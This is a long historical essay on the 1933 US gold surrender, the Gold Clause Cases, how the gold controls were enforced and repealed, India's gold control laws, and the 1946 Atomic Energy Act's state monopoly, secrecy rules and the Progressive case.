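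The leading private case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Co* (1935), concerned one interest coupon on a railroad bond, with a face value of $22.50. The holder, Norman, demanded $38.10, the value of the promised gold after the devaluation. Hughes accepted that the clause was meant to protect lenders against this kind of loss, and he rejected the argument that the railroad had to pay in gold coin only if it could get some.

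Norman still lost, because Hughes held that private parties cannot use a contract to put a subject beyond the reach of Congress. He wrote that contracts on matters Congress controls have "a congenital infirmity". He compared the case with an older one, in which a railroad had promised a free pass in 1871 to settle a claim for damages. That promise became unenforceable when Congress restricted free passes in 1906.

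The remaining question was whether gold clauses interfered with monetary policy. Hughes left that judgment to Congress unless it had acted arbitrarily, and he thought the evidence supported Congress. Debts with gold clauses totaled at least $75 billion. If creditors had demanded gold coin, they would have encouraged the hoarding that the government was trying to stop. If they had demanded the value of the gold in paper money, railroads, cities and utilities would have owed $1.69 for every dollar they had borrowed, while still earning their income in devalued dollars.

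Norman's lawyers also argued that Congress had taken his property without compensation. The Court relied on an 1871 ruling that the Fifth Amendment covers only direct appropriation, not losses that a tariff, an embargo or a change in the coinage may cause. Congress had reduced the gold in the dollar by about 6 percent in 1834, and nobody had treated that as a taking from creditors.

Later evidence suggests that many creditors lost little from this decision. Randall Kroszner (1999), in *Is It Better to Forgive Than to Receive?*, found that corporate bond prices rose along with share prices when the Court ruled. Bondholders had apparently expected that a 69 percent increase in debt would bankrupt many of the companies that owed them money.

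### The man who surrendered his gold certificates

The Court came closest to ruling on the surrender orders themselves in the case of Nortz, who owned gold certificates with a face value of $106,300. He demanded gold for them on the January 1934 deadline. The Treasury refused, so he handed them in under protest, received the same amount in ordinary currency and sued for another $64,334.07.

His lawyers disputed only the price, not Congress's power to make him give up the certificates. They compared the case with the government's commandeering of factory output during the First World War, and asked whether the government could have paid whatever it liked because the factories were not allowed to sell to anyone else.

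The U.S. Supreme Court's *Nortz v. United States* (1935) held that Nortz had lost nothing. If the Treasury had given him gold coin, he would have had to hand it back for the same number of dollars. He had no licence to keep it, no right to export it, and no free market in the United States in which to sell it. The official devaluation was also still two weeks away.

I think the Court should have given the requisitioning argument a better answer. It measured Nortz's loss by what he could lawfully do with gold, and the government had just made nearly every profitable use unlawful. A court could exclude the part of gold's value that came from its legal role as money, because the government had created that part. But gold also had a price in London that the American government had not set, and on the day the government paid Nortz $20.67 an ounce, it was paying miners close to the London price.

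These cases only partly support the claim, sometimes made, that the Supreme Court upheld the confiscation of gold. The Court said that nobody could successfully challenge the power to compel delivery, but Nortz had conceded the point, so the justices never heard an argument against it. None of the cases tested Executive Order 6102 itself.

### Why a wronged bondholder got nothing

The government had also put gold clauses in its own bonds. John M. Perry owned a $10,000 Liberty Bond, issued in 1918 to pay for the war. It promised repayment in gold coin "of the present standard of value". Perry asked for $16,931.25 when the bond fell due, and the Treasury offered $10,000.

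Government lawyers argued that an earlier Congress could not bind a later one. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Perry v. United States* (1935), Chief Justice Hughes rejected this argument. He reasoned that if Congress could change the kind of money it owed, it could also change the amount, and the credit of the United States would be "an illusory pledge". The Constitution gives Congress the power to borrow, which would be of little use if its promises did not bind it. Hughes also cited the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids questioning the validity of the public debt. He concluded that Congress had exceeded its powers when it voided the gold clauses in government bonds.

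Perry nevertheless received no damages. He could recover only his actual loss from the breach of contract, and Hughes measured that loss by what the promised gold coin would have been worth to him in the United States in 1934. Perry could not have exported the coin or sold it freely at home, and he had not tried to show that his $10,000 bought less than before. Hughes therefore concluded that paying him another $6,931.25 would be "an unjustified enrichment".

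Only three other justices joined Hughes's reasoning. Justice Harlan Stone supplied the fifth vote for denying damages, but he thought the Court should not have said that government bonds deserved stronger protection than private ones. He remarked that it would not help Perry to learn that he had an inviolable right and no remedy. The four dissenters agreed that Congress could not void its own gold clauses, so eight of the nine justices thought the government had broken a binding promise. Congress later withdrew the right to sue over such claims.

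### McReynolds's dissent

Justice James McReynolds, writing for the four dissenters in the *Gold Clause Cases*, accepted that Congress may regulate money and said that nobody before the Court was challenging the demand for gold. He objected to the purpose of the joint resolution. Congress claimed to be making all dollars equal, but in June 1933 paper dollars were already worth less than the legal gold dollar, and the resolution neither restored the old standard nor set a new one. He concluded that its real object was to reduce debts at the creditors' expense. The senator who had proposed the devaluation power in April had said much the same, predicting that it could move almost $200 billion of value away from people with bank deposits, bonds and other fixed investments.

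McReynolds also thought the majority's historical examples were poor, because neither measure was designed to cancel part of what borrowers owed. During the Civil War the government had made people accept paper money, but it had promised to redeem the notes in full-weight coin and did so from 1879. Congress made the small change of 1834 to bring gold back into circulation.

McReynolds's strongest argument was about damages. The government had made it illegal to hold gold, and then argued that creditors lost nothing when it failed to deliver gold. He wrote that a private debtor who put his assets out of reach in this way would be guilty of fraud, and that the ruling made default "both easy and safe". He also noted that Congress had already calculated a loss of this kind. In June 1934 it had authorized a payment of $23,862,750.78 to the Philippine government, then under American rule, because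 the devaluation had reduced the gold value of that government's deposits in American banks.

On 2 May 1933, one day after the deadline for surrendering gold, the Treasury issued more than $550 million of notes that still promised repayment in gold coin. Congress voided that promise five weeks later.

McReynolds's forecasts have held up less well. He warned that a government with this power could cut the dollar to a single grain of gold, and that "legal and moral chaos" was coming. But investors had already bought about $16.5 billion of government debt issued without gold clauses between May 1933 and early 1935, according to figures that Hughes cited. The economist Sebastian Edwards called his 2018 history of the episode *American Default*. The title is fair, but the Treasury could still borrow afterward.

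### Was the surrender needed for recovery?

Economists have much better evidence that the devaluation helped than that the surrender did. Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs (1985), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, compared ten European countries and found that those that devalued early generally recovered sooner. In the United States, output grew by more than 8 percent a year between 1933 and 1937. Christina Romer (1992), in *What Ended the Great Depression?*, attributed most of this recovery to growth in the money supply. She estimated that output in 1937 would have been about 25 percent lower if the money supply had grown only at its historical rate.

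The extra money came largely from abroad. Foreigners had good reason to sell gold to the Treasury at $35 an ounce, and political trouble in Europe later gave them another. The Treasury's payments for this gold added to the money supply. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz had already given a similar explanation in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), tracing the rapid growth of money between 1933 and 1936 to the higher gold price and capital flight to America. The Treasury's gold holdings rose from about 9,000 tonnes in 1935 to more than 19,500 in 1940, a larger increase than American householders could have supplied.

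The recovery also did not depend on spending the profit from the devaluation, since most of it was still held in the stabilization fund in August 1934. The government could have devalued without making anyone surrender gold. Britain had left the gold standard in September 1931 and let the pound fall without a general order for householders to hand in their gold. To protect its reserve, the American government mainly had to stop paying out gold and prevent its export, and it had done both by 10 March 1933.

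Fairness was a stronger justification for the surrender. If people had been allowed to keep their gold, those who had withdrawn it from failing banks would have made a 69 percent profit, while those who left their money in the banks, or returned their gold when Roosevelt first asked, would have made nothing. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), however, Friedman saw no difference in principle between nationalizing gold at an artificially low price and Fidel Castro's nationalization of land and factories in Cuba. A tax on the gain could have dealt with the windfall while leaving people their gold, though the government would have had to find the gold to tax it.

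The controls on private gold also helped the government in court. Perry lost because he could not have sold his gold coin in a free market. If Americans had still been allowed to own and trade gold, he could have pointed to a market price of $35 an ounce and shown a loss of 69 cents on every dollar. About $12 billion of government bonds with gold clauses were still outstanding in early 1935. Paying every holder on Perry's terms would have cost roughly another $8 billion, nearly three times what the Treasury had gained on its gold.

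## How the gold controls were enforced, evaded and repealed

Americans returned most of the gold they gave up in 1933 before the government ordered them to surrender it. Roosevelt's proclamation of 6 March stopped banks from paying out gold but did not require people to return what they had already withdrawn. According to Tao (2012), in *Historical Echoes*, people returned $370 million in gold coin and gold certificates between 4 and 15 March. That was about $50 million more than had left the banks since the start of the year. In its April bulletin, the Federal Reserve (1933) put the total at $645 million by 5 April, the day of the surrender order. In May it put the total at $770 million by 10 May, so people had returned more than four-fifths of that gold before the order.

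### Lists of names

On 8 March the Federal Reserve Board telegraphed the twelve Reserve Banks to ask for the names and addresses of everyone who had withdrawn gold since 1 February and had not redeposited it by 13 March. Roosevelt had asked for the lists, according to an account published by the Cato Institute, and the *New York Times* reported the request the same day. The Board later extended the redeposit deadline to 27 March, which gave people two more weeks to stay off the list. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (1933) wrote to its local banks to ask for names on the new terms.

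Congress was meanwhile passing a law that threatened hoarders with up to ten years in prison. People brought gold to the Reserve Banks in coat pockets, suitcases and trucks. In its annual report, the Federal Reserve attributed the returns to civic duty and the possible publication of hoarders' names. But once the banks reopened, people also had less reason to keep any kind of money at home. About $580 million of ordinary currency also came back by 5 April, although the lists of hoarders covered only gold. The threats probably had some effect, since people returned more gold than they had withdrawn that year, while about $250 million of the currency paid out in February and early March had still not been returned in May.

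After the April order, the Department of Justice took over enforcement and sent agents to ask about 5,000 listed people what they had done with their gold. By late September, known hoarders had surrendered $38.9 million, according to TIME's *JUDICIARY*. This was less than a twentieth of the roughly $865 million in coin and certificates returned between March and December.

Attorney General Homer Cummings planned to give the remaining gold holders a final warning, then release their names to the newspapers before going to grand juries. The plan appears in a *New York Times* report that New Zealand's *Evening Post* reprinted as *The Gold Problem* (1933). Agents had found 200 or more people who refused to give up their gold. *TIME* wrote that about 30,000 citizens were defying the orders, presumably including many whom no agent had confronted.

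The reprinted report also attributed a $649 million fall in the gold and gold certificates held outside the Treasury and the Reserve Banks to the surrender order. The fall is that large only if it is measured from the end of February, five weeks before Roosevelt signed the order.

Suspicion of hoarding could hurt people who had broken no law. Arthur Stone Dewing, a finance professor at Harvard Business School, had withdrawn $30,000 in gold to protect a construction contract for a water company he ran. He redeposited it as soon as the bank holiday ended. When he later resigned, people in Cambridge said that Harvard had fired him for hoarding. TIME reported that his dean had complained that the withdrawal exposed the school to public criticism and had also objected to his attacks on Roosevelt's policies.

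### How much never came in

Friedman and Schwartz (1980), in *New Deal Changes in the Banking Structure and Monetary Standard*, give the best-known estimate of how much gold people kept. Between the end of February 1933 and the end of January 1934, gold coin outside the Treasury and the Reserve Banks fell from $571 million to $287 million, and gold certificates fell from $649 million to $178 million. People had therefore turned in about half the coin and almost three-quarters of the certificates. This difference is what one would expect if holders were thinking about price, because coins were worth more than their face value abroad, while a certificate that nobody would redeem was worth no more than an ordinary banknote and was illegal to own.

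The amount of coin outstanding fell by $204 million in March and by only $32 million in April, the month of the order.

Federal Reserve statisticians assumed that most of the missing $287 million had been lost, destroyed, exported without a record or put into collections. They dropped it from the figures, including those for earlier years. Friedman and Schwartz tested the assumption by estimating each leak separately:

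| What could have happened to the $287 million | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Lost, 1907–1933 | $12.7 million |
| Exported without a record, 1907–1933 | $80 million |
| Handed in between June 1934 and June 1960 | Less than $12 million |
| Unexplained | About $182 million |

To estimate losses, they assumed that $1 in every $1,000 of the coin in circulation, which averaged $490 million, disappeared each year. That was roughly the rate for one kind of banknote, and people probably lose gold coins less often. To estimate exports, they looked at money that immigrants sent home and travellers spent abroad, and applied a ratio from the late nineteenth century. They thought the result was probably too high.

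They concluded that people had illegally kept the bulk of the $287 million. The unexplained part alone, about 8.8 million ounces, is nearly a third of the coin outstanding in February 1933.

The figure is a remainder, so it includes every error in the other lines. It also includes coins that collectors held legally. Still, unrecorded exports would have to be more than three times the estimate to account for all the missing coin, and an error that large seems unlikely. Henderson (2010) suspects that officials revised the old figures because governments dislike admitting civil disobedience. That is possible, but the Federal Reserve did acknowledge that an unknown amount remained illegally in private hands.

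### Frederick Campbell's gold bars

Frederick Barber Campbell, an elderly New York lawyer, kept his gold openly. He bought 27 bars in two lots, in October 1932 and January 1933, and paid Chase National Bank to store them. They were worth about $135,000 at the old official price. On 13 September 1933 the bank reminded him that it would have to report the bars and then surrender them unless he had a licence. Three days later Campbell demanded them back. Chase refused and filed its own return on the gold.

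Campbell sued the bank on 26 September, and within two days a grand jury indicted him for failing to file a return himself. According to TIME, the government had chosen the largest hoarder on its list for its test case. Campbell risked disbarment as well as prison, and said "if I have to go to jail, I don't care." Prosecutors soon added a second charge of continuing to own gold without a licence.

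On 16 November the federal judge John Woolsey ruled in *Campbell v. Chase Nat. Bank of City of New York* (1933) that Congress could control gold bullion and could authorize officials to requisition it. Roosevelt's August order barred people from retaining any interest in unlicensed gold. Woolsey held that this went beyond prohibiting hoarding and was a requisition, because owners had to give up their title. He held that Roosevelt lacked the power to requisition gold because Congress had given it to the Treasury secretary.

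Woolsey connected this point to the right to compensation. The government implicitly promises to pay for property only when an authorized official takes it. In 1900 an army general had seized a mining claim in Alaska for a military post, and the Supreme Court later held that the government owed the owner nothing for the period before the secretary of war approved the seizure. So people who obeyed Roosevelt's order might lose their gold with no enforceable claim to payment, though they risked prison if they refused. Woolsey called the order's effect confiscatory.

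Woolsey dismissed the charge of owning gold without a licence. He also called the April order invalid for the same reason, though only in passing, because nobody had charged Campbell under it. Campbell had argued that filing a return in September would have meant admitting he had ignored the April order. Woolsey answered that Campbell should have filed the return and objected to particular questions on it.

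The court therefore dismissed only part of the prosecution, and Woolsey ordered Campbell to stand trial on the charge of failing to file. Campbell's suit against Chase also failed, because it was a contract dispute between two New York parties and did not belong in a federal court.

The government fixed the defect in six weeks. On 28 December Henry Morgenthau, then acting Treasury secretary, issued a new order under the correct section, with Roosevelt's approval. The order, reproduced in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Order of the Secretary of the Treasury* (1933), required immediate delivery of gold and dropped the $100 allowance for coins. The New York Reserve Bank asked other banks to telegraph or telephone any customer they believed still had gold.

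Chase gave Campbell's gold bars to the Treasury on 2 January 1934, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Campbell v. Chase Nat. Bank* (1934). The new order entitled him to about $135,000 for them at the old price, but by the end of that month they were worth about $229,000. In October the Supreme Court declined to hear his two civil cases, according to *Constitutional Law* (1934), a note in the *Michigan Law Review*.

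### Later cases and the 1933 double eagles

Most people prosecuted later traded in gold or lived near gold mines. The San Francisco jeweller Gus Farber sold thirteen $20 gold coins without a licence, and the buyer helped the Secret Service catch him. Agents arrested Farber, his father and twelve others in four cities and seized about $24,000 in gold. Louis Ruffino, who lived in California's gold country, was caught with 78 ounces of gold. He lost the gold, was fined $500 and was sentenced to six months in jail. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1940.

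At first a collector could hold only two gold coins of each type. In July 1954 the Treasury declared that every gold coin minted before 5 April 1933 was of interest to collectors and removed the limit, so people who had kept old coins could now hold any number of them openly.

The government was much more persistent about one coin, the 1933 double eagle. The Mint struck 445,500 of these $20 pieces but never officially issued any, and it melted nearly all of them. Somebody stole at least twenty, and a Philadelphia jeweller, Israel Switt, sold several to collectors. The Secret Service began looking for them in 1944, the same year that King Farouk of Egypt bought one and the Treasury mistakenly gave him an export licence. In 1996 agents at a New York hotel arrested Stephen Fenton, a British dealer who was trying to sell what he said was Farouk's coin. The coin sold at auction in 2002 for $7.59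 million, including $20 to make it legal money, and the government and Fenton split the proceeds under a settlement.

Switt's family produced ten more coins, which the Mint kept. A jury found in 2011 that they were stolen government property, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the family's appeal in 2017. The government's claim was based on theft from the Mint, although people often cite its pursuit of the coins as the last act of the gold ban. The claim would have been equally valid if Americans had always been free to own gold, so it survived the ban's repeal by more than forty years.

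### Why the ban lasted until 1974

The bank runs of 1933 had ended about three weeks before the surrender order, but the ban soon served a second purpose, protecting the gold reserve. From 1934 the Treasury sold gold to foreign governments and central banks at $35 an ounce. If Americans could also have bought at that price, they could have drained the reserve whenever they expected the dollar to fall.

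By 1960 foreigners held so many dollars that this danger looked real. The American gold stock had fallen from almost $25 billion in 1949 to under $18 billion, and in October the price in London briefly reached about $40 an ounce. An American who bought gold in London paid in dollars, which could end up at a foreign central bank, which could then ask the Treasury for gold at $35. In January 1961, a few days before he left office, President Eisenhower forbade Americans to hold gold abroad and gave them until 1 June to sell what they had. President Kennedy extended the restrictions to gold coins abroad in July 1962.

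On 15 August 1971 President Nixon stopped selling gold to foreign central banks, so private purchases could no longer drain the reserve in this way. The ban still lasted three more years. Treasury officials worried that Americans would spend heavily on imported gold and weaken the dollar. Most people also did not miss owning gold, which their families had not been free to buy for a generation.

Pressure for repeal came from a fairly small group. James Blanchard, a young gold enthusiast from New Orleans, founded the National Committee to Legalize Gold in 1971 and had a plane tow a "Legalize Gold" banner over Nixon's second inauguration. In Congress, Representative Philip Crane and Senator James McClure of Idaho, a mining state, took up the cause.

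Congress passed a repeal in September 1973 but let the president decide when it would take effect, and Nixon did not act. In August 1974 Congress set the date itself, in a bill about American contributions to the World Bank's fund for poor countries. President Gerald Ford signed it, and private ownership of gold became legal on 31 December. Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, had asked for a delay. In October 1977 Congress allowed gold clauses again, but only in new contracts, so the clauses it had voided in 1933 stayed void.

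Traders bid the price of gold up to about $195 an ounce at the end of December 1974 because they expected Americans to rush to buy it. The rush did not happen. A week later, the Treasury offered two million ounces at auction and sold fewer than 800,000, at around $165. By August 1976 the price was close to $100. Americans who badly wanted gold had probably already bought old coins, jewellery or mining shares, and speculators had bought ahead of everyone else.

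### Gold control in India

Gold controls were harder to enforce in India, where families across the country, including poor ones in villages without a bank, kept their savings in gold jewellery. A bride's gold was often the only substantial property she owned. The country mined very little gold and had restricted imports since 1947, so the Indian price was well above the world price. Smugglers profited from the difference, many by shipping gold from Dubai, where buying it was legal, and landing it on India's west coast.

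In January 1963, soon after a border war with China, India's finance minister, Morarji Desai, announced gold control rules under wartime defence powers. He wanted to save foreign currency by reducing Indians' demand for gold. Owners had to declare any gold that was not jewellery. Dealers and refiners needed licences. Goldsmiths could not make new ornaments of more than 14 carats (58 percent gold), although customers were used to 22 carats (92 percent).

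Customers did not want 14-carat jewellery, and many goldsmiths lost their livelihoods. Newspapers reported suicides among them. The government relaxed the rules for small goldsmiths later that year and dropped the 14-carat limit in 1966.

The Gold (Control) Act of 1968 made a revised system of controls permanent. Ordinary people could not own gold bars. They could own jewellery, which they had to declare only if an individual had more than two kilograms or a family more than four. Dealers still needed licences, while self-employed goldsmiths needed certificates and could keep only small stocks of unworked gold. Both had to keep records that inspectors could check. In 1969 India's Supreme Court upheld the act as a whole but struck down several sections, including one that let officials grant or refuse dealers' licences on very vague grounds.

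Parliament repealed the act in 1990 after the finance minister, Madhu Dandavate, proposed it. The government wanted it repealed because it had not stopped smuggling or reduced the demand for gold, it exposed small goldsmiths to harassment by officials, and customs law already dealt with smugglers.

Smuggling continued after the repeal because the import restrictions remained and kept the Indian price high. It fell only after 1992, when the government began letting returning Indians bring in gold for a modest duty. It grew again when the government raised import duty to 10 percent in 2013. This is fairly good evidence that the price gap mattered more than the rules on who could own or work the metal.

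### Intermediaries, prices and patience

Both governments could control gold well where it passed through a business that kept records. Chase knew the serial numbers of Campbell's bars and reported them to the government, so his refusal to cooperate made no practical difference. Indian inspectors could examine a goldsmith's books. Neither government could search every home, and neither seriously tried. The burden therefore fell hardest on people who were easy to find, such as India's certified goldsmiths, who had to account for their stock, unlike smugglers, who kept no accounts.

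The American controls look more successful largely because they had an easier aim. They were meant to rebuild the Federal Reserve's gold reserve, and they did so even though people kept perhaps a third of the coin. If the aim had been to eliminate private hoards, the same result would have been a failure. India needed much wider cooperation because it wanted to change how millions of families saved. Americans who handed in gold in April 1933 at least got money that bought just as much at the time, while India offered families nothing comparable.

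An owner can also hide gold for years and lose little except the use of the money, because gold doesn't rust, go out of date or need maintenance. A $20 gold coin hidden in a drawer in 1933 became legal to keep in 1954, and at the end of 1974 its gold was worth almost $190.

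## State monopoly: atomic energy after 1945

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a state monopoly on fissionable material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Congress had very little to confiscate. The US Army already held practically the whole American supply in 1945, because its own contractors had made it. By contrast, millions of people owned gold when the American government took control of it in 1933.

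The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian agency ownership of all fissionable material in the country and of almost every plant that could make it. It also made most knowledge about nuclear energy secret, whoever discovered it. Congress let private companies own reactors from 1954 and nuclear material from 1964, but the state monopoly on weapons and the special secrecy rules are still in force.

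### How physicists began the secrecy

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, and within months many physicists saw that a bomb might be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee working at Columbia University, tried from February 1939 to persuade colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back papers that could help Nazi Germany. His first attempts failed, partly because he could not reach an agreement with the leading French group. Officials showed little interest, and in April 1940 an American admiral suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. By June a committee of scientists was reviewing papers on fission before publication. Withheld papers were to appear later with their original dates, so that nobody would lose credit.

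One withheld paper showed that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the substance in a reactor that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist writes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that the German programme might have gone very differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

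The army took over the bomb project in 1942. General Leslie Groves ran it as the Manhattan Project and let people see only the information they needed for their jobs. Civilian science administrators had introduced this practice in 1940 to convince the armed forces that professors could keep secrets, though many scientists later blamed the army for it.

### The May-Johnson and McMahon bills

War Department lawyers drafted a peacetime law in the last weeks of the war, and on 3 October 1945 President Truman urged Congress to pass it. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored the bill. It would have created a part-time commission and given much of the power to an administrator and a deputy, both of whom could have been military officers. Groves and two leading science administrators testified that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power.

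May allowed one day of hearings. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, accepted the bill with some misgivings, but many scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were furious. They expected the army to keep controlling their research in peacetime, and they objected to the penalties for breaking security rules. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists these as ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, but the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gives the prison term as five years. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists thought "nationalization" of atomic research would be a fatal error and talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown.

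The scientists formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists and won support from groups such as the League of Women Voters. Truman dropped the bill before the end of the year. On 20 December Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, introduced a replacement with a full-time civilian commission that would also hold the bombs. His draft left basic research free and restricted only "related technical information". Groves thought the security provisions were too weak and wanted the army to keep the bombs.

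In February 1946 newspapers reported a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which the defector Igor Gouzenko had exposed. *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein 2013) recounts that Groves had leaked the story himself. He was not very worried about the spying, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important. But the news badly damaged the opponents of secrecy. Senators also found it hard to distinguish basic science from technical information. In April the committee added strict secrecy rules and an official role for the military to the bill. The House then added FBI checks on everyone with access to secrets, and a possible death sentence for betraying them. Truman signed the act on 1 August.

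The scientists had won civilian control of atomic energy but lost on secrecy. They had protested against long prison terms, but the new law allowed executions. Wellerstein considers its secrecy rules much worse than those in the May-Johnson bill, which would have relied on the ordinary system for military secrets. By spring, the scientists' movement was losing momentum, and its members mainly wanted some law that kept the army from taking charge.

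### What the state owned under the 1946 act

The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred title to all fissionable material, existing or future, to the new Atomic Energy Commission and entitled previous owners to just compensation. Only the commission could hold title, but it could let a laboratory or hospital keep material for research or medicine, though never enough for a bomb. After 60 days, unauthorized possession was a crime.

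Congress also made the commission the only owner of plants for producing fissionable material, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a weapon within a reasonable time. The commission could hire companies to run its plants, subject to frequent inspection. General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state for the commission, and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge. Private firms therefore had custody of state-owned plants and knew how they worked.

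No company could own a power reactor, although Congress did not ban them by name. The act forbade the commission to license any private activity that produced fissionable material, apart from small-scale research. Because a uranium reactor makes some plutonium, which is fissionable, as it runs, this rule excluded any practical private reactor.

The rules for ore were looser. Private miners could dig up uranium and thorium, but needed a licence to sell or export more than trivial amounts. The commission could guarantee prices to encourage prospecting, or requisition ore and pay for it. The government reserved the uranium in public lands for itself. Congress also barred companies and people who had worked on the bomb project from using confidential information about deposits to profit from claims on public land.

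The act banned patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or nuclear weapons. It revoked existing patents of this kind, with compensation, and required inventors to report such inventions to the commission, usually within 60 days. For civilian inventions that used nuclear energy, the commission could force the patent owner to license the invention to others for a reasonable royalty.

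Owners who disputed the commission's valuation of their property were paid half that amount at once and could sue for more. This was fairer than the treatment of gold owners in 1933, who had no such procedure for disputing the official price. Compensation also cost the government far less than in 1933, because there were few owners.

### The civilian commission and the military

The president appointed the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission with the Senate's approval, and they could hold no other job. The armed forces sent representatives to a Military Liaison Committee, which the commission had to consult on all military matters. If the committee objected to a decision, it could appeal to the secretaries of war and the navy. If either secretary agreed, he could take the dispute to the president, who had the final say.

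Only the commission could make nuclear weapons, unless the president authorized the armed forces to make them. The commission needed the president's consent to make weapons, renewed at least once a year, and he also decided how much fissionable material it would produce. A joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives supervised the commission, and no more than five members from either house could belong to the same party. The committee became unusually powerful because its members could see information that they could not discuss in public or with most of their colleagues.

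### Restricted Data

The 1946 act created a legal category called Restricted Data. It covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. It excluded data that the commission had decided was safe to publish.

Nuclear information was secret from the moment it existed until officials released it, a rule that lawyers and historians call "born secret" or "born classified". Ordinary military documents, by contrast, become secret only when an official classifies them. The nuclear rule made no exception for private discoveries, so a physicist working alone could in theory produce data that she had no clearance to possess.

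Anyone who passed on Restricted Data with reason to believe it would harm the United States or help a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if they intended either result. Judges could impose death or life imprisonment only if the offender meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended the sentence.

Wellerstein describes the definition as a failed attempt to be clever. Congress wanted the commission to enforce secrecy without being able to create new secrets, so it defined the secrets in the law itself. The drafters gave little thought to private discoveries because the act left almost no private nuclear industry to make them. Wellerstein thinks the definition is probably unconstitutional.

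For thirty years the government avoided testing its authority, because people did what it asked. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb that the physicist Hans Bethe had written for *Scientific American*. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. All four stopped, even though the commission had given them permits for the work.

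### The Progressive case

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check the technical details of an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, the freelance writer who wrote it, had no security clearance and said that all his information came from unclassified sources. Officials replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and on 8 March the government sued.

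The government wanted to remove only certain technical passages. Its lawyers argued that information from public sources can become secret when someone combines it, because the combination may reveal what the separate pieces do not. The magazine argued that other countries either had the information or could easily get it, and that the government could not ban publication based on guesswork.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) sided with the government and blocked publication of Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that the article would not enable anyone to build a bomb in a basement. But it contained concepts that he could not find in the public record, and he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches. His main argument was that wrongly stopping the article would seriously violate press freedom, but a later court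 could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war.

Warren first offered the parties a panel of mediators, an idea he took from the Federation of American Scientists. The federation, which had campaigned against the May-Johnson bill under a slightly different name, now urged the magazine to consider the damage the article could do. The parties did not agree to mediation, and Warren issued a preliminary injunction in late March. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

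The injunction bound the magazine, its editors and Morland, but other people could still look for the same information. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer, then described the bomb in a letter to another senator. The *Madison Press Connection* published Hansen's letter on 16 September.

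The Justice Department gave up its case against *The Progressive* the next day. It also dropped an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported. *The Progressive* had already spent $150,000 on lawyers, and it published Morland's article in its November issue.

By suing, the government also showed readers which article to take seriously. Before the case, few people could have known whether a freelance writer's account of the hydrogen bomb was right. A cabinet secretary's sworn statement that publishing it would endanger the country was fairly good evidence that the account was accurate.

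The case only weakly supports the "born secret" doctrine. Warren relied on the definition of Restricted Data, but he also found that publication would cause direct and immediate harm, and he said this finding would have justified an injunction without any statute. He therefore did not have to decide whether the government can stop a private person from publishing merely because her work fits the definition. The government withdrew before a higher court decided the question.

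The Department of Energy has since become more cautious. Under a 1998 rule, only the energy secretary or the deputy secretary can classify privately produced information, and must do so personally and in writing. The secretary first used the rule in 2001, for a method of separating isotopes with lasers. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) called that the most recent use of a "constitutionally questionable" power. Because one of these two officials must decide to classify it, private information is no longer born secret in practice, even if the statute implies otherwise.

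### The attempt at international control

American officials were proposing an international monopoly while Congress was designing a national one. In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy. The State Department asked a group of advisers for a plan, which they finished in March. Their report is named after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. Oppenheimer supplied most of the technical ideas.

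The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed a UN agency that would control the world's uranium and inspect every facility that used much of it. Countries could develop peaceful nuclear energy but not nuclear weapons. The advisers who wrote the report did not trust inspection alone, because a national plant could switch quickly from power to weapons. They wanted the agency to run the dangerous work, so that any country operating its own enrichment plant would already be breaking the rules. The plan relied on controlling materials, an idea now familiar from proposals about AI chips, rather than on keeping science secret.

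Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN in June. Baruch made several changes:

- The countries would agree on punishments for violations in advance.
- No permanent member of the Security Council could veto a punishment.
- Inspectors would have full access to the Soviet Union.
- The United States would keep its few bombs until the Soviet Union had shown that it was not building any.

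The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that the United States destroy its bombs first, after which each government would police itself. In July the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific and invited Soviet observers. By September Baruch had told Truman that he saw no prospect of agreement. The UN commission endorsed the American approach on 30 December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

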